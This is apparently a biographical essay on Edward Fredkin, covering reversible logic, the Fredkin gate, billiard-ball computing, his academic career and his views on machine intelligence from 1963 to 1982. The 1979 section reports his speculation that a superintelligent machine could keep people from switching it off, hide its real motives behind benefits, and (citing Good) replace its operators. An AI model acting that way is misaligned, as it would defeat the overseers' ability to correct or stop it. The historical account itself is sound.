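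The broader idea of a computed universe may well be older. Fredkin often told a story, also in the 1969 paper, about explaining it to John McCarthy. McCarthy suggested looking for rounding errors in physics, like those computers make when they cut off long decimals. Fredkin scoffed that McCarthy was imagining "an IBM 709 computer in the sky".

Konrad Zuse, a German computer pioneer, had a similar idea independently and published it first, in a 1967 article and the 1969 book *Rechnender Raum* ("Calculating Space"). Zuse also proposed that space might be a grid, but he mostly thought of the cells as holding continuous values, or at least whole numbers, while Fredkin wanted them to hold single bits. Fredkin heard about Zuse in late 1969, had the book translated into English and arranged for him to visit MIT.

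### Caltech and the problem of heat

Fredkin spent 1974–75 at Caltech as a Fairchild Distinguished Scholar. He and Richard Feynman had agreed that he would teach Feynman about computers and Feynman would teach him physics. They argued fiercely about whether the world was finite. Feynman had already suggested in lectures in 1964 that space might not be continuous. Fredkin believed he had given Feynman the idea, though Wolfram doubts it.

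At Caltech, Fredkin ran into an objection to his theory. Since the 1950s, computer scientists had generally followed the mathematician John von Neumann in assuming that every step of a computation must give off heat. But physicists believe that the basic laws of motion are reversible and lose nothing. If computing always wasted energy, the universe could hardly be a computer.

Landauer had shown in 1961 that the unavoidable heat comes from erasing information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If it outputs 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, and the information about which they were is lost. Losing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Fredkin concluded that a computer could avoid this heat if it never erased anything.

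His theory did not strictly need this. Wright points out that an irreversible computer can simulate reversible physics, as ordinary computers do, but Fredkin thought such an arrangement would be "aesthetically obnoxious".

He was also not the first to show that reversible computing was possible. Bennett had described a reversible version of the Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, in 1973. Fredkin contributed a way to build something like an ordinary computer out of reversible parts. His approach was also easier to explain, and Bennett's article with Landauer (1985) gave the Fredkin gate as an example of the models that were easiest to describe.

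### The Fredkin gate

Fredkin talked about reversible logic in his classes, and students were writing term papers on it by 1978. That year he hired Tommaso Toffoli, an Italian researcher who had just finished a second doctorate, on cellular automata. Fredkin and Toffoli (1982), in *Conservative Logic*, finally published the gate. It has a control bit, C, and two data bits, A and B. If C is 0, the data bits go straight through, and if C is 1, they change places. (The 1982 paper used the opposite convention.)

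| Input (C, A, B) | Output (C, A, B) | Number of 1s, in and out |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 0 |
| 001 | 001 | 1 |
| 010 | 010 | 1 |
| 011 | 011 | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 101 | 110 | 2 |
| 110 | 101 | 2 |
| 111 | 111 | 3 |

Every output appears exactly once, so each output determines its input. A second Fredkin gate undoes the first by swapping the bits back. The gate also preserves the number of 1s, because it only moves bits. Fredkin and Toffoli wanted this number to stand in for the conserved quantities of physics, such as energy.

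Fixing B at 0 gives AND. If C is 0, the 0 stays at B out. If C is 1, A moves across to B out. B out is therefore 1 only when A and C are both 1. Fixing A at 0 and B at 1 gives a copy of C at A out and its opposite, NOT C, at B out. AND, NOT and copying are enough to build any logic circuit.

The AND gate built this way also produces two unneeded outputs, which Fredkin and Toffoli called garbage. Discarding them would release the heat the gate was meant to avoid, and a large circuit would produce garbage at many gates. They solved this by running the circuit forwards, copying the answer onto spare bits, and then running the circuit in reverse. The reverse run turns the garbage back into the constants that went in, leaving only the original input and the answer.

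Fredkin later complained to Wolfram that Toffoli "really hadn't done much" for the paper, and that the better-known Toffoli gate was only a special case of his own. The second complaint cannot be right as stated, because the Toffoli gate changes the number of 1s when it flips one bit if two others are both 1, and a Fredkin gate never changes that number.

### Billiard balls

The paper also describes a way to compute with colliding balls. According to Wolfram, Fredkin had the idea in 1980, with Feynman's encouragement, though Wright dates it to Fredkin's year at Caltech. Identical balls move at the same speed across a frictionless table. A ball at a particular place and time means 1, and no ball means 0.

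Two paths cross at right angles. A ball that arrives alone goes straight on. Two balls that arrive together bounce off each other onto new paths, parallel to the straight ones but displaced to the side. A ball on a displaced path therefore means that both balls were there, which is AND, while a ball on a straight path means that only one was. Fixed mirrors steer the balls between collisions and delay them where necessary. Feynman and a colleague, Andrew Ressler, worked out one way to build a Fredkin gate like this, and Fredkin's student Norman Margolus worked out another.

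Reversing the motion of every ball would run the whole computation backwards. Nobody could build such a table, because the slightest error in a ball's path would grow with each collision. Fredkin and Toffoli raised the problem of noise but did not solve it. Ordinary computers suppress noise by using far more energy than Landauer's minimum. The paper put the excess at eight to twelve orders of magnitude at the time.

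Engineers are still trying to narrow the gap. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing was testing a chip designed to recover some of the energy that ordinary chips lose as heat.

Fredkin thought the billiard balls also supported digital physics. He was convinced that a simple reversible cellular automaton could imitate them, and he persuaded Margolus to look for one. Margolus found a rule with two states and a small neighbourhood. This showed that bits on a grid can behave like colliding particles, although real particles also obey relativity and quantum mechanics.

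### The 1981 conference and quantum computing

In May 1981 Fredkin helped organise the first Physics of Computation conference, at MIT's Endicott House. Nearly fifty researchers from physics and computing came, according to the magazine extract in *40 Years of Quantum Computation and Quantum Information* (2021). Fredkin had wanted to call the conference "Physics and Computation", but Feynman objected. Feynman gave a talk there, "Simulating Physics with Computers", on the relation between quantum mechanics and computation. Garfinkel, in *Tomorrow's Computer, Yesterday*, credits the conference with helping to launch quantum computing.

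Quantum computing made the gate famous in the 1990s. Apart from measurement, every operation in a quantum computer has to be reversible, which rules out an ordinary AND gate but not a Fredkin gate. Programmers of quantum computers call it the controlled swap. It can be used to compare two quantum states. The control starts in an equal combination of 0 and 1, so the gate produces a combination of the swapped and unswapped states. After one more operation on the control, measuring it always gives 0 if the states are identical, but only half the time if they are completely different.

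Fredkin had little interest in the usual form of quantum mechanics. He hoped it would turn out to follow from a classical cellular automaton.

### Losing tenure at MIT

Fredkin returned to MIT in 1975 and soon began teaching a course called "Digital Physics". By then, computer scientists had lost interest in cellular automata. Albert Meyer, an influential professor, apparently told him that anyone who didn't think the subject was dead was "out of it". Fredkin told Wright that good students would start working on his ideas and then give up, because their friends warned them it would ruin their careers.

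Fredkin managed to set up a small Information Mechanics group with Toffoli and Margolus. They built a machine for running cellular automata, with 65,536 cells that could change colour sixty times a second, and later a $1,500 circuit board that did the same job in a personal computer.

Fredkin used to say that MIT had "tricked" him out of his tenure. In Wolfram's version, he agreed in 1986 to become an adjunct professor because of his outside business, without realising that adjuncts have no tenure, and the department got rid of him. Wright dates the change to the early 1980s, when Fredkin was also president of a Boston television station and somebody pointed to MIT's limit on outside work. Fredkin found the adjunct salary insulting, refused it and never got round to teaching, and MIT did not reappoint him when his term ended in 1986. Wright's dates are more convincing, because he was writing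 only two years after the events and Fredkin had become president of the station in January 1982. So Fredkin probably gave up tenure in the early 1980s and lost his professorship in 1986.

### Boston University and Carnegie Mellon

Larry Sulak, chairman of physics at Boston University and a neighbour of Minsky's, then hired Fredkin as a professor of physics. Fredkin stayed for about six years. Sulak had asked Wolfram for a letter about him, and Wolfram wrote that some of Fredkin's ideas were "pretty nutty" but that there was much substance in what he had to say.

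Wright noted in 1988 that Fredkin had published nothing on digital physics. Fredkin published a journal article on it, "Digital Mechanics", in 1990. In *A Physicist's Model of Computation*, signed from Boston University, he compared reversible computing to the work of Sadi Carnot, who understood heat engines by treating them as reversible. In *A New Cosmogony*, a paper for a workshop in October 1992, he assumed that space, time and every other physical quantity are discrete at some scale, and asked what might have happened before the Big Bang. He came to prefer the name "digital philosophy" for the whole set of ideas, and published a long introduction to it in 2003. In 2005 he and Daniel Miller described a reversible three-dimensional cellular automaton with two states that could carry out any computation, but they had not found the rule for the universe.

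Fredkin's last academic post was at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, which had given him its Dickson Prize in Science in 1984. It is not clear when he became a professor there, but Boing Boing's *Ed Fredkin and the universe as a computer* described him as one in August 2009, with a post at MIT as well. He was still a Distinguished Career Professor in robotics at Carnegie Mellon in 2022, the year before he died.

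## How he came to speak publicly about machine intelligence

Fredkin's earliest known published statement on artificial intelligence is in his November 1963 article on time-sharing in *Computers and Automation*, which appeared when he was 29 and running his own company. Most of the article is about the equipment and programs that let many people use one computer. But Fredkin began his history of time-sharing with a list of beliefs about thinking machines, and he spent much of the last page on what would come after the human race.

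### Six beliefs from the 1950s

Fredkin wrote that in the 1950s it was already clear to many computer people that:

1. computers would eventually think;
2. the main problems would be knowing what to do and how to do it;
3. computers would help people do it;
4. carrying out the plan would be a programming task;
5. computers would help with the programming;
6. people needed systems and languages that let them use as much of a computer's ability as they required.

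The list amounts to an argument for time-sharing. If building a thinking machine was a programming job, and computers could help people program, researchers needed constant access to good computers, which they could afford only by sharing them. Fredkin therefore saw time-sharing as a step towards artificial intelligence as well as a way to save money.

He probably had his own friends in mind when he wrote "many computer people". McCorduck writes in *Machines Who Think* (1979), a history of artificial intelligence, that John von Neumann, the most eminent computer designer of the period, thought computers would never be able to think. Fredkin gave John McCarthy most of the credit for the opposite view. He wrote that McCarthy had done pioneering work in almost every area that would eventually make artificial intelligence possible.

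The expectation that computers would help with programming has held up well, since AI systems were writing much new software by late 2026. In mathematics, Fredkin described a more modest goal, which was to make complicated formulas as easy to manipulate as simple ones are with pencil and paper. Computer algebra programs reached it long ago, and AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove.

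### The next step in evolution

At the start of his closing remarks, Fredkin wrote that people were still better than computers at most things, but that computers were better at generating random numbers, just as refrigerators were better at keeping cool and supernovae at blowing up. Computers were unusual, he wrote, because their abilities kept growing and were spreading into work that only the human intellect had been able to do.

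Fredkin then asked where people would fit in if somebody developed artificial intelligence, and answered that it would be "a next step in the evolutionary process". He said that people, as the "prototype intellectual creature", would look as primitive compared with what came next as the first creature to crawl out of the ocean did compared with a sabre-toothed tiger. Until now, people had contributed to evolution only by passing on their genes. They could contribute deliberately by building artificial intelligence, which Fredkin thought would be a great distinction.

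The analogy is loose, because tigers descended from early land animals through natural selection, whereas engineers would have to design the machines. Fredkin half conceded that the idea might have come from trying to fit artificial intelligence into "the over-all scheme of things". For support he pointed to Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist at Stanford, who had tried to guess what species would evolve from mankind and concluded that it would be artificial intelligence. Fredkin's notes give references for several other people's work but none for this.

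The idea was a century old by then. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about the dangers of AI, starts with the English writer Samuel Butler. In 1863 he warned that people were creating their own successors, and he wanted every machine destroyed. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1959 the statistician I. J. Good described machines designing ever better machines, which would lead to either a Utopia or human extermination, and said it was important to give them the aim of serving people. Fredkin expected much the same succession but did not mention any danger in 1963.

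He expected that once artificial intelligence became dominant, human intellectual skills would "no longer be very useful in the solution of problems". He thought people were hardly using their minds, so it would be ironic if their time as the dominant species ended before they had discovered what their minds could do.

His remedy was J. C. R. Licklider's man-computer symbiosis, in which people and computers work as one intellectual team. In Fredkin's summary, Licklider held that people should build this partnership first and then use it to tackle artificial intelligence. Licklider had allowed that the partnership might last ten years or five hundred before machines could do without people. Fredkin wanted it both to speed up the creation of artificial intelligence and to raise human science and art to a level they had never reached. He did not discuss how these aims conflict, since the sooner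 the partnership produced machines that no longer needed people, the less time people would have to enjoy their new creativity.

He also said nothing about how people would earn a living, which was the subject of the magazine's editorial in the same issue. The editorial quoted a forecast that by 1970 the United States would have 84 million workers and 75 million jobs, and pointed out that no amount of retraining would close the gap. It called for a federal authority to control automation and guarantee everybody work.

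### Feathers and flight

Fredkin's MIT professorship gave him a larger audience. In an undated film held by the archive Historic Films, he predicted that computers would eventually have most of the characteristics of life, and that the next step in evolution might be a new species, neither biological nor genetically related to anything else on Earth. The film also shows Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute worked on from 1966 to 1972, so it probably dates from around 1970 or a little later.

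In 1977 Fredkin told *The New York Times* that a thinking machine required engineering and science, and that "we already have the engineering". He added that people didn't need to understand everything about themselves to build a machine that thought better than they did: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." The newspaper repeated the remark in his obituary, which Greenspun quotes in *Remembering Ed Fredkin*.

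The comparison is a good answer to the view that building a mind requires a complete theory of the brain, though the remaining science could still be hard. The first aircraft builders didn't need a theory of feathers, but they had to learn how wings produce lift and how to control an aircraft in flight. Fredkin claimed that artificial intelligence lacked only knowledge of this kind, and that existing computers were already good enough to use it.

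### The warning of 1979

Fredkin sounded far more worried in his interview with Pamela McCorduck for *Machines Who Think*. He began with how fast machines could communicate, and imagined two artificial intelligences, Sam and George, standing close together to exchange information as quickly as possible. A person knocks on Sam and asks what they are talking about. By the end of the question, Sam has probably said more to George than all the people who ever lived have said. Sam can only answer, "Things in general." Fredkin suspected that machines would hardly communicate with people unless the machines condescended to.

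He also expected intelligent machines to have goals of their own, whatever people did. He said there might be a way to postpone or even avoid this, but he didn't know of one. He thought it would be very hard to keep a machine "a million times smarter than you as your slave".

He also did not think anyone could prevent the technology from spreading. He said he could buy a machine for five dollars that was better than one that had cost five million dollars twenty years earlier, which means the price had halved about once a year. He thought a paper boy would one day be able to buy enough computing power for artificial intelligence with a month's earnings. Some "mad genius", or even a child working alone, might then build on other people's research and finish developing it in private.

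Fredkin was answering Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had argued that people should not get computers to do certain things. Fredkin thought that licensing computers had never been practical, and that a ban might work only if governments everywhere suddenly made any use of electricity a capital offence.

McCarthy had suggested asking an artificial intelligence what to do. Fredkin objected that this assumed "the good guys" would have one first. He also argued that switching the machine off would not work, because a machine that clever could make sure nobody wanted to. It might provide a few benefits, such as cures for diseases, whatever its real motives. According to Muehlhauser, Good had made a similar argument in 1970, suggesting that a machine could recommend its own operators and later replace them with robots.

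Fredkin concluded that the only reasonable course was to develop artificial intelligence in the way that promised to be best for the whole of society. Refusing to work on it would leave it to somebody else. He said the Russians were working on it "like crazy". He didn't think they were evil, but he thought they too could see that the first person to build such a powerful machine might be a mad scientist in the mountains of Ecuador. He argued that only another artificial intelligence could detect what the scientist was doing, so society needed the technology to protect itself.

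This reasoning can drive the race it describes, because if each country believes that someone else will build a dangerous machine and that only its own machine can protect it, every country has a reason to hurry. Fredkin was clearly aware of the rivalry, but his answer relied on responsible people building the machine first, which is what he had objected to in McCarthy's position.

Muehlhauser's timeline leaves Fredkin out, and none of its earlier entries includes a fear of the lone inventor like his. He was right that computers would become cheap enough for almost anyone to own. But the best AI systems also came to need vastly more computing, and they were built by large companies with huge data centres.

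### Colleagues who told him to wait

Fredkin told McCorduck that he couldn't persuade anyone else in the field to worry as he did. His colleagues got annoyed when he raised the subject. Some agreed with him but thought talking about it would be a disservice to the world, and others advised him to wait until artificial intelligence was more obviously on its way. He thought that would be too late, because once machines started to become intelligent, they might cover in hours what had taken human society tens of thousands of years. If this happened at Stanford, the power might go to the university's AI laboratory and not to the United States.

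He was less alone than he claimed. In the same chapter, Marvin Minsky said that some people ought to be worrying about whether artificial intelligence would be a huge disaster or one of the best events in the universe. Ten researchers had also met at Lake Como in Italy in 1972 to discuss the social implications of their work. Powell, in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, found that researchers including McCarthy predicted risks from machine intelligence but put off acting on them to an uncertain future. This fits Fredkin's complaint about being told to wait, though it suggests his colleagues disagreed with him mainly about timing.

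### How much computing power?

Around 1980 Fredkin argued about computing power with Philip Greenspun, then an MIT undergraduate. People at the time dreamed of owning a VAX-11/780, which cost about $500,000, had 8 megabytes of memory and carried out about a million instructions a second. Greenspun thought AI research was pointless because computers would have to be a thousand times more powerful before they could do anything resembling human thought. Fredkin replied that a single VAX might be enough if somebody discovered the secret.

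In 2023, Greenspun decided that both of them had been wrong. He compared the VAX with a graphics card from 2020 that could do up to 30 trillion arithmetic operations a second. The two machines' operations are not really equivalent, but if they were, the VAX would need almost a year to do what the card could do in a second. The card also had about a thousand times as much memory.

A reader of Greenspun's article recalled an old argument on Fredkin's side, that if speed were the only thing missing, researchers should have been able to build a computer that was intelligent but slow. That is true in principle, but modern systems get their abilities by training on enormous amounts of data, which would have taken a VAX longer than any researcher could wait. Fredkin's claim could still be right, since nobody has proved that there is no shorter route, but the systems that eventually worked don't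 support it.

Greenspun also remembers Fredkin saying that computers and AI research should be licensed, because "a kid in Brazil" might build an artificial intelligence, use it to predict the stock market and become the most powerful person on the planet. Yet Fredkin had told McCorduck that licensing was impractical. He may have changed his mind, or thought licensing desirable but unworkable. The remark about Brazil sounds like Fredkin's worry about Ecuador, but Greenspun was writing more than forty years later, so McCorduck's book is the better evidence for Fredkin's views at the time.

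### Three great events

Fredkin claimed that the arrival of artificial intelligence ranks with the creation of the universe and the appearance of life. The earliest dated version is in a BBC clip, *Scientist, Edward Fredkin on historic significance of AI; 1982* (1982), filmed for the science series *Horizon* and dated 21 March 1982. The inventor Ray Kurzweil opened a talk in June 1995 with a version of the claim, without giving its source. The talk was published in *Turing's Prophecy* (Kurzweil, 2001).

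Fredkin's wording differs between the two versions. On the BBC he called the creation of the universe "obviously the biggest and most important event", life an "almost magical organising principle", and artificial intelligence a very different kind of life that was "equal in importance", presumably to the first kind of life. In Kurzweil's version all three events are equal, and the creation of the universe is only "a fairly important event". Both versions list the events in the same order and call life an organising principle, so Fredkin had probably worked out the speech and gave it more than once. Kurzweil's wording must come from another interview or a different part of this one.

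In Kurzweil's version, Fredkin also offered some reassurance. He said that machines dig ditches better than people and cranes lift more, and that this didn't make him feel bad. He mentioned John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill, and said that intellectuals now faced an "intellectual steam hammer". They needn't feel threatened, he said, because it was far-fetched to think that people had to be the best in the universe. This addresses wounded pride but not the danger he had described to McCorduck, because he expected artificial intelligences to have goals of their own, which cranes don't have.

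In 1963 Fredkin welcomed artificial intelligence and gave no warnings about it. By 1979 he feared what it might do and who might control it, but he still wanted people to build it. In 1982 he again expressed only admiration for it on the BBC, though the clip lasts about a minute.

### Prizes for chess and theorem proving

In 1980 Fredkin also funded three prizes for computer chess, of $5,000, $10,000 and $100,000. Belle, built by Ken Thompson and Joe Condon at Bell Laboratories, won the $5,000 prize for becoming, in 1983, the first computer to play at master level. Deep Thought, which began as a graduate student project at Carnegie Mellon and could play at grandmaster level, won the $10,000 prize at the end of the decade.

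The $100,000 prize was for beating the reigning world champion. IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in May 1997, and its makers collected the prize that year. Two of them, Feng-hsiung Hsu and Murray Campbell, had also worked on Deep Thought. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million chess positions a second, using chips designed for the purpose. Fredkin had thought that a VAX might be enough for a full artificial intelligence, but winning his prize for chess alone took vastly more computing power.

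He funded prizes for automatic theorem proving as well. Nobody ever won the main one.

### Computers for the Soviet Union

By then Fredkin had a business interest in small computers. Greenspun recalls him flying his own plane to Pittsburgh, where he was an executive at Three Rivers. The company released the PERQ, an early personal computer, in 1979.

In 1984 he tried to get personal computers into the Soviet Union, the country he had described to McCorduck as a rival in artificial intelligence. The United States and its allies restricted computer exports to the Soviet bloc, so he needed governments as well as manufacturers to cooperate.
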